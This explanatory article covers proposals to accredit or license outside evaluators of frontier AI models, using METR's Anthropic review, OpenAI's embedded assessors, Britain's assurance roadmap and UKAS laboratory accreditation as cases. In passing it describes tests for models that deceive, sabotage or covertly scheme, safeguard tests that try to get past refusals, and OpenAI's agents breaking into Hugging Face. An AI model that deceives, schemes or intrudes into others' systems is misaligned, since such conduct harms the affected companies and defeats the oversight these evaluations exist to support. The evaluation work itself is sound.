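# Proposals to accredit or license third-party evaluators of frontier AI models

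## What it means to accredit or license an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI model or reviews the safety practices of the company that builds it. The evaluators discussed here work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Accreditation is a formal finding, by a body with some authority, that an evaluator is competent and impartial enough for a stated task, while a licence is a legal permission that an evaluator must have to do the work. Few rules yet determine who is qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and since 2025 governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed ways to decide this.

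For now, the company that builds and releases a model (the developer) usually picks its own evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers typically show outsiders non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish. Taking part is voluntary, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

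At an October 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's adversarial testing programme, pointed to the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which outside evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Two years later, OpenAI brought evaluators on site and told NPR that no standards existed for that kind of work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

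### What evaluators do

A capability test measures what a model can do, especially things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote it before taking its present name in February 2025. The least laborious method is an automated set of questions, with answers graded by a second model. In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model software tools and a goal, such as finding a secret string of text on a target computer. Experts also probe the model by hand, which goes deeper but covers less ground. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as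 internet search. The institute estimated that a light automated round took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that an intensive round with full expert probing could take several weeks.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, treats propensity tests as a separate category because what a model tends to do is different from what it can do. These tests check whether a model deceives its users, sabotages work or pursues goals its developers did not intend. In safeguard tests, the evaluator tries to get round the developer's filters and the model's refusals.

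Other evaluators work mostly with documents and people. Developers publish reports arguing that the risk from their models is low, and a reviewer with access to the unpublished evidence can judge whether it supports that conclusion. Auditors check whether a developer meets a stated rule or keeps its own published commitments. Brundage and his co-authors use "audit" more broadly, for deep checks that also include technical tests, and wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist.

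Different evaluation tasks require different skills. A team that is very good at breaking safeguards may not know how to establish whether a company followed its own procedure after an incident, and an accountant may have the opposite strengths. A finding that an evaluator is competent therefore means little unless the task is specified.

Few organisations evaluate frontier AI models, and none of those described here needed a licence to start. The best known is probably METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though developers give it access and tokens (the units they use to measure model usage), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims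 its developer does not share. Among commercial firms, Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and the consultancy Accenture has begun to work as an evaluator for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Vals AI, which tests models on specialised professional tasks, grew from 8 to about 30 staff in 2025 and has raised $40 million, its chief executive told the Greek business site newmoney in *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. Among government bodies, UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

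### One evaluation, from request to published result

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 gives a fair picture of current practice at its best. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR set out to learn whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI in its own research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied data on training and computing power, looked at test scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

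METR published the findings on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

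The contract let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions relied on the removed material. METR's conclusions did rely on it, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder for others to check but defended it as a trade-off.

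In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had chosen METR as its evaluator and had the right to cut text from the review, so this public disagreement is decent evidence of METR's independence. It is much weaker evidence that METR was right, since nobody outside can redo the analysis.

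The terms vary by developer and by evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce has six weeks on site to study the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has four months. Goodfire will monitor models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This makes it at least partly a supplier.

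Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the four assessors credible partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He also thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Both judgements seem right, but without a common standard for such work, nobody can say how large a shortfall is acceptable.

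### The chain of trust

Some of the evidence about a frontier model will always stay private because it would help attackers or competitors. When a developer claims, for instance, that its model gives no serious help to someone building a weapon, the public therefore relies on an evaluator to examine the private evidence and report whether the claim holds. Readers of the report have to trust the evaluator. Infobae noted that in METR's case they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

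Trust in evaluators currently rests on reputation. Specialists have read METR's work for years and know how it is likely to behave, but a newspaper reader, a judge or a legislator has no quick way to tell METR from a firm set up last month to sell favourable reports. An accreditor examines the evaluator's staff, methods, finances and security, publishes its finding, and can withdraw it. It does not repeat the evaluator's tests or vouch for the model.

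Financial auditing has worked this way for a long time. Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so an auditor does, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting alongside $25 million for audits, according to Brundage and colleagues, which gave Andersen strong reasons to keep the client happy. Congress tightened the rules afterwards, but the board's inspectors have still repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail. Inspecting the auditors seems to make bad work easier to find without preventing it.

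An accreditor also needs backing from a government, a court or other accreditors. Otherwise, the question of whom to trust moves from the evaluator to the accreditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance (checking and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy), so she has a commercial interest in how that question is answered.

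### Five kinds of recognition

Proposals use several words for recognising an evaluator, sometimes loosely. The table runs from the least legal force to the most.

| Term | Meaning | Legal force | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A statement that a person, product or management system meets a standard | None by itself | An electric kettle with a safety mark |
| Accreditation | A formal finding by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent and impartial for a stated task | None by itself, though a law or contract may demand it | A calibration laboratory that checks a pharmacy's scales |
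| Registration | Entry on a public list subject to conduct rules, with little or no prior test of skill | Breaking the rules can cost the holder its place | A tradesman on a local list of approved traders |
| Designation | Official recognition as qualified, which others may do without | The holder's findings can count officially where others' do not | A garage whose roadworthiness certificates the state accepts |
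| Licence | Legal permission to do a given kind of work | Working without one is unlawful | A doctor |

A certifier checks products, people or companies, while an accreditor checks the certifier, the laboratory or, in this case, the evaluator. Nobody is in a good position to certify a frontier model as safe, and UK AISI judged in its early paper that the science was too new for that. An accreditor would attest only that the evaluator is competent, and the value of even that assurance depends on how reliable the tests are.

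The formal weight of an assessment can depend on the assessor's legal status, as the British Standards Institution (BSI) shows. BSI already certifies companies' AI management systems to an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2026 it launched a pilot service to assess biometric AI systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, following the procedure in the European Union's AI Act. But it cannot yet issue the certificate that the Act recognises, because it is still working towards designation as a "notified body", the EU's term for an official assessor. Until then, the service only helps customers prepare, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The procedure would stay the same if BSI were designated, but the result would then carry formal weight.

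A legally required licence can be less rigorous than voluntary accreditation. A government could license anyone who fills in a form, while a voluntary accreditor might send experts to watch a laboratory at work for days. A scheme's name also may not match its effect. The Gas Safe Register, for example, works as a licence because British law bars anyone not on it from fitting gas appliances for a living. The American measures also need to be judged by their effect as well as their names. California has chosen state designation with a public register of auditors, while bills in Congress would create federal licences.

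### Why the proposals came in 2025 and 2026

Proposals to accredit or license evaluators arose partly because rules began to call for outside evaluators without settling who counts as one. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to giving independent external evaluators sufficient access, time and resources. In September 2025, the UK government noted in its plan for AI assurance that evaluators struggled to get the information they needed. Once a law or code requires an independent evaluation, a developer can satisfy it with a weak evaluator unless someone sets a minimum standard.

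The other cause is the events of 2026. In July OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in all. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in their companies. At the end of that month leading developers signed a White House accord pledging, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, described a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates calling for independent assessment. By late November Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change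 Company Behavior* (2026) listed who licenses the auditors and who pays them among the things to watch at a Washington conference.

### Three questions to ask of any proposal

The proposals differ on who accredits evaluators, by what criteria, and with what legal effect. At present, developers choose their own evaluators and set their own criteria. Anthropic, for example, asks for expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company. Being chosen by a developer gives an evaluator no official standing.

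Candidates for the role of accreditor include national accreditation bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI, and agencies that do not yet exist. The accreditation bodies have little experience with frontier models, and the government testers have little experience with accreditation.

Criteria have to cover skill at the particular kind of evaluation, independence in funding and staffing as well as in name, and security. An evaluator with deep access holds some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and Hurel and colleagues count model theft and compromised credentials among the risks of giving outsiders access. Strict security requirements might favour large consultancies over small research groups, even though the small groups often have the necessary skill.

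The legal effect of a proposal depends on whether evaluators may work without recognition, whether developers must hire a recognised evaluator, and whether a good report from one protects the developer in court. A proposal can be lenient with evaluators and strict with developers, by letting anyone test models but accepting only a recognised evaluator's report as proof that the developer has met its duty.

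## The United Kingdom: a profession first, accredited firms later

The UK set out its plan for judging AI evaluators in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 3 September 2025. The roadmap covers all kinds of AI assurance, so evaluators of frontier models are a small part of its subject. Ministers chose to start with individuals by helping to build a profession with a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. They would revisit certifying or accrediting firms once the market had matured.

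Growth was the main motive. DSIT argued in its *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to Parliament on the same day, that assurance would give businesses the confidence to adopt AI and could become a large industry. DSIT was designing a scheme to help young firms win customers, which probably explains some of its caution about strict requirements.

### The market and what holds it back

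DSIT counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. It estimated that they employed about 12,500 people and had a gross value added (the value of what they produce, minus the cost of what they buy in) of £1.01 billion in 2024. In an earlier analysis, from November 2024, DSIT had estimated that there were 161 UK-based assurance firms. It did not reconcile the two numbers, but the larger one presumably includes foreign companies or companies for which assurance is a sideline. The UK government acknowledged that independent third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market, so 524 is a poor guide to how many independent evaluators the country has.

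The department also projected that the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The projection is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. The roadmap refers to an economic analysis of the market but does not explain how the analysts reached this figure, how much each barrier costs, or what would happen if the barriers stayed. In June 2026 a director of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, spoke of a six-fold increase over the next decade, or about £6 billion, according to *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* by BCS, the professional body for people who work in computing. In the same month techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) put the potential at nearly £19 billion.

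The UK government named four problems: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but DSIT found it difficult to establish their quality, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Technical standards are unfinished, so buyers have no clear standard to hold assurance firms to.

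AI assurance skills are scarce partly because there is no agreement on what they are. An assurer may need to know machine learning, law and governance, and firms told DSIT that they struggled to find people with all of these skills. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms trained their auditors in house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. "There's no university course for this," said one contributor to *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article by ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants.

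The problem of access to information also arose in the negotiations between METR and Anthropic. Companies hold back training data, models or internal documents because they worry about commercial secrets, or because they do not know what an assurer needs and fear handing over too much. On innovation, the department was concerned that new capabilities require new tests, but the market gives firms little reason to invest in those tests, and developers and assurers have few places to work on them together.

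### Three ways to vouch for quality

DSIT considered three approaches, which would check people, methods and firms respectively. It left out product certification, so none of the three would certify that a particular AI model is safe.

The UK government described two routes for individuals. In professional certification, a person develops expertise through training and earns a certificate, and the government can require that accredited trainers run the scheme. In professional registration, a regulated industry authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as in teaching, dentistry and law. This is much stricter than entry on a public list. DSIT used the UK Cyber Security Council as its template. The Council has written a standard of competence and commitment for security professionals and defined specialisms, so that employers can see who has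 the skills they require.

For methods, a certifier would examine an assurance process, such as a bias audit or performance test, and issue a quality mark for it. The roadmap does not specify who the certifier would be. Its example is a BSI service that tests algorithms and datasets using ISO/IEC 24027, an international standard for measuring bias. A customer would know roughly what a certified audit contained, and a British firm could show the mark abroad.

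The government had practical doubts about this approach. Certification can be slow and expensive, which hurts small firms. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out. Assurers also tailor their work to each client and combine methods as they go. DSIT also worried that certifying a method now would imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to change the method later. This last worry seems the most serious for evaluators of frontier models, since a test that was demanding for one generation of models may reveal little about the next.

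UKAS would accredit firms themselves to do testing, inspection or certification. (The next section covers how UKAS does this and whether it could do it for a frontier evaluator.) DSIT thought that assurance firms offered too many different services for one set of requirements to cover them all. For the near term, it suggested a more modest step called accredited management system certification. UKAS accredits a certifier, which then checks that an assurance firm is run in a way that delivers a consistent service. This would catch a badly organised firm, but it would not establish that the firm's tests measure anything useful.

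### Why people came first

DSIT concluded that professionalisation had "the greatest potential" in the near term. It found that the market was not yet mature enough for the other two models, certifying processes and accrediting firms, because too few standards existed to support them. There was also demand for a profession. BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals had already developed certificates in data science. Firms could use their staff's certificates to win business, and people entering the field would know which training was worth paying for.

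Even for individuals, the department thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard at once, so it broke the work into stages. A consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps beginning with AI auditors, whose field is more mature than the rest of the market.

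This order is sensible, but the argument for it is uneven, because the lack of standards also counts against certifying people. An examiner will have trouble testing whether an auditor can do a good audit if nobody agrees on what one looks like. People are still easier to start with, because a code of ethics and a broad list of skills need much less technical agreement than a certified test does. The department could start on the code and the list straight away.

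The drawback of starting with a profession is that individual credentials show nothing about the employer's funding, security or other business with the client. Arthur Andersen's auditors were qualified accountants, but their qualifications did not protect Enron's investors. Most of the worries about frontier evaluators in the previous section, such as who pays them and who may cut text from their reports, concern the organisation and its contract.

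In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountants' institute's head of technology policy, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence and competence but said that how assurance is performed matters equally. She pointed out that assurers could already apply the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, a general standard from auditing, though she added that people could debate whether it was sufficient. The institute's members already work to such standards, so they would benefit from their wider use. These standards seem best suited to audits of whether a developer kept its published commitments, and poorly suited to tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

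### The consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. DSIT convened it for an initial year. BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as vice-chair. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The consortium also includes two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

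techUK runs an industry advisory group for companies that build, buy and use AI. It described the division of labour this way: BCS leads on the profession, while NPL and UK AISI anchor the work on measurement and innovation. UK AISI is not on the list of founding members, and neither is any organisation whose main business is testing frontier models. There are also observers, whom BCS does not name in its announcement, and some of them may have that experience.

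The consortium has five workstreams, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. Three follow the roadmap in covering skills, ethics and information access. The fourth covers data standards and aligning the British framework with those of the EU and the US, and the fifth covers how the profession should grow. Each has a deliverable due within the year. BCS called a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that practitioners follow the code of ethics, and the consortium plans to produce a registration process along with the code. The fifth workstream will address the open question of whether the eventual scheme should certify people or register them.

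Several of the organisations answering these questions have an interest in the answers. BCS already recommends that the government require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status. It can cite a survey it ran with YouGov, in which 85% of UK adults thought IT professionals working on systems with a public impact should have to join a register and follow an independent code. The question covered IT professionals in general, and AI assurers are a small subset of them. BSI sells certification and UKAS charges for accreditation. It would be hard to find people who know how to run such schemes and have no stake in them, but this consortium is unlikely to conclude that a profession is unnecessary.

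By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a finished code, skills framework or information map. The consortium's year runs to the middle of 2027, so they are not late. In July a new Prime Minister abolished DSIT, the department that had written the roadmap and convened the consortium. AI strategy and UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, which does not mention assurance. Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was awaiting official confirmation of where the consortium would sit. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept the AI brief and now attends cabinet. In September the deputy president of BCS was still making the general case that the AI industry needs to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry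 needs to 'professionalise'*).

### The £11 million fund

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The government repeated that date on 29 January 2026 in a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and on the same day announced £10.5 million for a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL.

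Most of the fund appears to have gone to that centre. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes it as part of the £11 million, and NPL called it a cornerstone of the fund. If so, about £500,000 was left for everyone else. If the fund also has to cover VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, which is more than the whole fund. The accounting is uncertain because the government's progress report lists the fund and the centre as separate items. There is no public record of an open round in the spring or since, or of an award to any assurance company, so the government appears to have missed its date. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the fund as active in late July and named no recipients.

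DSIT signed the contract on 21 January 2026 without a competition, on the ground that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The contract, which is public, runs from April 2026 to March 2030. The centre is to create testing tools, research good practice in evaluation and help companies validate new assurance products. Its performance targets are undemanding: at least three research outputs and three events a year, plus a few joint projects and outreach sessions. These targets measure activity, and NPL could meet them all without any evaluator adopting its methods.

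The autumn 2026 Budget gave UK AISI, the government's own tester, another £120 million, about eleven times the size of the innovation fund. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists nothing for the assurance profession among its highlights. The Treasury said that the institute would use the money to develop standards against the risks of AI, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. DSIT had held off accrediting firms because it lacked standards, and for frontier models those standards now look more likely to come from UK AISI than from the consortium.

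### How much of this reaches frontier evaluators

The work on information access has the most to offer evaluators of frontier models. The UK government recognised that some assurance needs only documents, while other kinds need "white box" access to a system's inner workings. It cited a pilot of secure enclaves by UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These protected computing environments let an evaluator work on a model without the developer giving up its secrets. If the consortium's guidelines listed what each type of evaluation requires, an evaluator could cite them when negotiating with a developer, and a reader could see when a developer had offered less. The guidelines would be voluntary at first, and DSIT said only that the government would explore ways to put them into practice in the future.

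NPL's centre could also help, since its contract calls for a focus on highly capable systems. An accreditor needs a way to tell whether a test gives the same result when another team runs it, and measurement laboratories are good at answering that kind of question.

The profession suits frontier model evaluation less well. The Turing Institute research found that all auditors need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and their sector, and to be able to judge an AI system's effects on society. Someone with those skills could review whether a developer followed its own safety policy, but a team that tests whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems needs hackers, and one that tests for help with biological weapons needs biologists. A framework that covered all these specialists as well as auditors of recruitment software would have to be very general, and a frontier developer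 would learn little from a certificate based on it. If the consortium begins with auditing, as techUK expects and the roadmap indicates, evaluators who mainly read documents and interview staff will benefit long before those who test models.

No British rule requires a frontier developer to hire an evaluator. In April 2026 an MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied in writing that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that UK AISI's role was to build evidence about the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without such a requirement, recognition in Britain benefits an evaluator only if customers value it. That may be enough for a firm selling to British banks and hospitals, which increasingly ask for independent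 checks, but it gives METR, in California, no obvious reason to apply.

Ministers have treated frontier testing and the assurance market as separate tracks. When another MP asked in May how the government was ensuring responsible development, Narayan listed UK AISI and "a wider AI assurance sector" separately, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). The roadmap makes the same distinction: UK AISI deals with the security risks of advanced AI, and assurance covers the whole chain from developers to users. Most of the market's work is at the users' end. Disseqt AI, an assurance firm, was one of the British companies that won a place in a government-backed scheme in December 2026. It will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, on ways to stress-test and monitor AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading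 Indian tech firms*.

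## Whether existing accreditation bodies could accredit a frontier evaluator

An evaluator of frontier models could apply today to UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. UKAS's rules allow for kinds of work it has never assessed. Such an application may first need a development project, which takes the applicant time and money, according to UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021). UKAS also considers applicants from abroad, so METR could apply from California. What readers of METR's reports could infer from a certificate would depend on what UKAS examines.

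### What an applicant goes through

The applicant first lists the activities for which it wants accreditation, known as its scope. Accreditation covers only those activities, so a laboratory accredited to test drinking water for lead is not accredited to test for asbestos. The applicant sends UKAS its technical documents and a description of how it manages its work, and signs an agreement giving assessors access to its staff, records and sites.

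UKAS then picks a lead assessor, normally one of its own employees, and technical assessors or experts who know the field. The applicant learns their names in advance and can object to anyone with a conflict of interest. It can also ask for an informal visit to find gaps before the formal assessment. The visit takes one to four person-days, according to UKAS's *Pre-assessment*. UKAS may point out gaps but may not advise on how to fill them, because it would then be judging its own advice.

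In the formal assessment, the UKAS team reads records, interviews staff and normally watches them work. Watching a frontier evaluator would be awkward because it often works on a developer's systems with a model that is still secret, and the developer would have to admit the assessors too. They sign confidentiality undertakings, but a developer that limits what its own evaluator may see is unlikely to welcome more observers. UKAS accepts demonstrations where live work is impractical, so the evaluator could run its tests on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The assessors would learn a lot about the evaluator's technique but little about how it copes when a developer withholds information.

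The team writes up its findings, and the applicant has up to three months to show that it has corrected any failings. A separate decision-maker at UKAS reviews the team's recommendation and makes the final decision. UKAS then publishes the scope on its website, though it may agree to leave out details for security reasons.

UKAS first checks the accredited body about six months later, then annually, with a full reassessment in the fourth year. Over the four years, assessors must cover every activity in the scope at least once. The body must report significant changes in its staff, equipment or technical capability, and UKAS can visit with little or no notice. UKAS can suspend, narrow or withdraw accreditation, but an independent decision-maker must approve any sanction.

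Annual visits suit a laboratory whose methods change slowly, but a frontier evaluator may rewrite its tests for each generation of models. UKAS asks for an application at least three months before it assesses an addition to the scope. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, allows a flexible scope, under which a laboratory may change its methods within limits that the accreditor has already checked. A frontier evaluator would almost certainly need a flexible scope. UKAS would then be vouching for the evaluator's ability to design new tests, which is harder to judge than its ability to run a fixed one.

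### What UKAS's AI programme covers

UKAS's work on AI has centred on management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run itself. The relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers leadership, risk management, operational controls and how an organisation reviews its own performance. UKAS assesses certifiers such as BSI against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management.

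In September 2025, seven certifiers were near the end of a UKAS pilot and 12 more were in a second group, with UKAS assessors watching audits in the UK, the US, China and India. BSI became the first to gain accreditation that November, almost two years after the standard was published. ISOQAR followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). LRQA is also accredited. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the pilot has ended and UKAS now handles applications as part of its normal work.

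Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is not evidence of skill in testing a model. If BSI certifies a developer, its auditor will have checked that the developer has a process for assessing the risks of its AI, that someone is responsible for it, and that staff follow it. The auditor can do this without prompting the model. UKAS will have checked that BSI does such audits competently. Neither BSI nor UKAS needs to know how to test whether the model can break into a computer network. An evaluator would gain little by getting the certificate for itself, because it would show only that the evaluator manages its own use of AI responsibly.

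UKAS's accreditation of testing laboratories is more relevant. It rests on another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and would put the evaluator's own tests under examination.

### A cyber evaluator against the laboratory standard

IAS, an American accreditation body, explains in *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* that accreditors applying ISO/IEC 17025 examine how a laboratory is run and its technical competence, including its staff, methods, equipment and the validity of its results. A hypothetical evaluator might apply for accreditation for a single test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. It gives the model hacking tools and a simulated company network, sealed off from the internet, and counts how often the model takes control of the network within a fixed computing budget.

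A frontier evaluator can meet the requirement of impartiality today. The standard requires a laboratory to prevent commercial or financial pressure from affecting its results, and to keep looking for threats to its impartiality and deal with those it finds. It allows clients to pay for the work, as they do at most laboratories. A non-profit that takes no fees would meet the requirement more easily, but a commercial firm with good safeguards could also pass. However, there is a lack of guidance on evaluators' dependence on developers for access to models, so UKAS's assessors would have to decide for themselves how much dependence on one developer is too much.

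Existing accreditation bodies could mostly assess staff competence as well. The evaluator must define the skills each job needs, check that its staff have them and authorise individuals for specific tasks. Security testers can already take recognised exams. But there is no established qualification in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, and a low score can result from a weak tester as easily as from a weak model.

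UKAS would also need competent people. For its ISO/IEC 42001 work, it formed an advisory committee and contracted outside specialists. The people best able to judge a frontier cyber test mostly work for rival evaluators, developers or UK AISI, and an applicant could reasonably object to being assessed by some of them.

Method validation is the hardest requirement. A laboratory may use its own method but must show that the method is fit for its purpose. To validate a test for lead in water, a laboratory adds a known amount of lead to a sample and checks that the test finds it. An evaluator testing for hacking ability has no model whose ability is already known to check its test against. It can partly validate the test by varying the prompts and tools to see whether the result holds, giving the same tasks to human professionals, and checking the automatic scoring by hand. It cannot yet show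 convincingly that success on a simulated network predicts success on a real one, where defenders respond to attacks.

Written standards would help here, but they are unfinished. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that is meant to make the results of generative AI benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) reproducible and comparable. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, is helping to develop ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on assessing AI systems.

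Shared methods also have limits. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said that running generic benchmarks and attack prompts against a client's system is a useful start but not enough, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). He wants tests customised to the system and the threats it faces. If he is right, good evaluators will keep departing from any common method and will have to validate each departure themselves.

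The evaluator can calculate part of its measurement uncertainty, meaning how far the result might be from the true value. If the model takes over the network in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%, the Wilson interval, a common formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, puts the true rate between about 15% and 52% with 95% confidence. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the range is 24% to 37%. That is about a third as wide but takes ten times as many attempts, and long attempts use a lot of computing power.

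This calculation treats the attempts as independent repeats of the same set-up. It leaves out the evaluator's choices, such as the wording of the instructions or the size of the computing budget, which may well affect the results more than chance does. Where a rigorous calculation is impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts an estimate based on experience with the method. The evaluator could therefore formally meet this requirement, even though nobody has much experience with a test that is a few months old.

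Traceability means that a measurement links back, through an unbroken chain of comparisons, to an agreed reference. A pharmacy's scales, for example, link back to the kilogram. A success rate has no such unit, so the evaluator would have to use an accepted reference method or material instead, as the standard allows. Cyberattack tests have no accepted reference. A shared reference network would fill much of this gap if a neutral body such as NPL held it and kept it out of models' training data. The evaluator can freeze its own simulated network and record the version of every tool, but it may still have to rely on the developer to say which model it tested, because an evaluator that reaches a model over the internet cannot easily confirm which version is answering.

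Laboratories also check their work by testing identical samples and comparing the results. UKAS already accredits organisations that run these comparisons in other fields. Evaluators could compare results on an open-weight model as soon as someone organised it, but for an unreleased model the developer would have to give several evaluators access at the same time. The standard requires comparisons only where they are available and appropriate, so an evaluator could still be accredited without them. UKAS would then lack the best evidence that the evaluator's results are correct.

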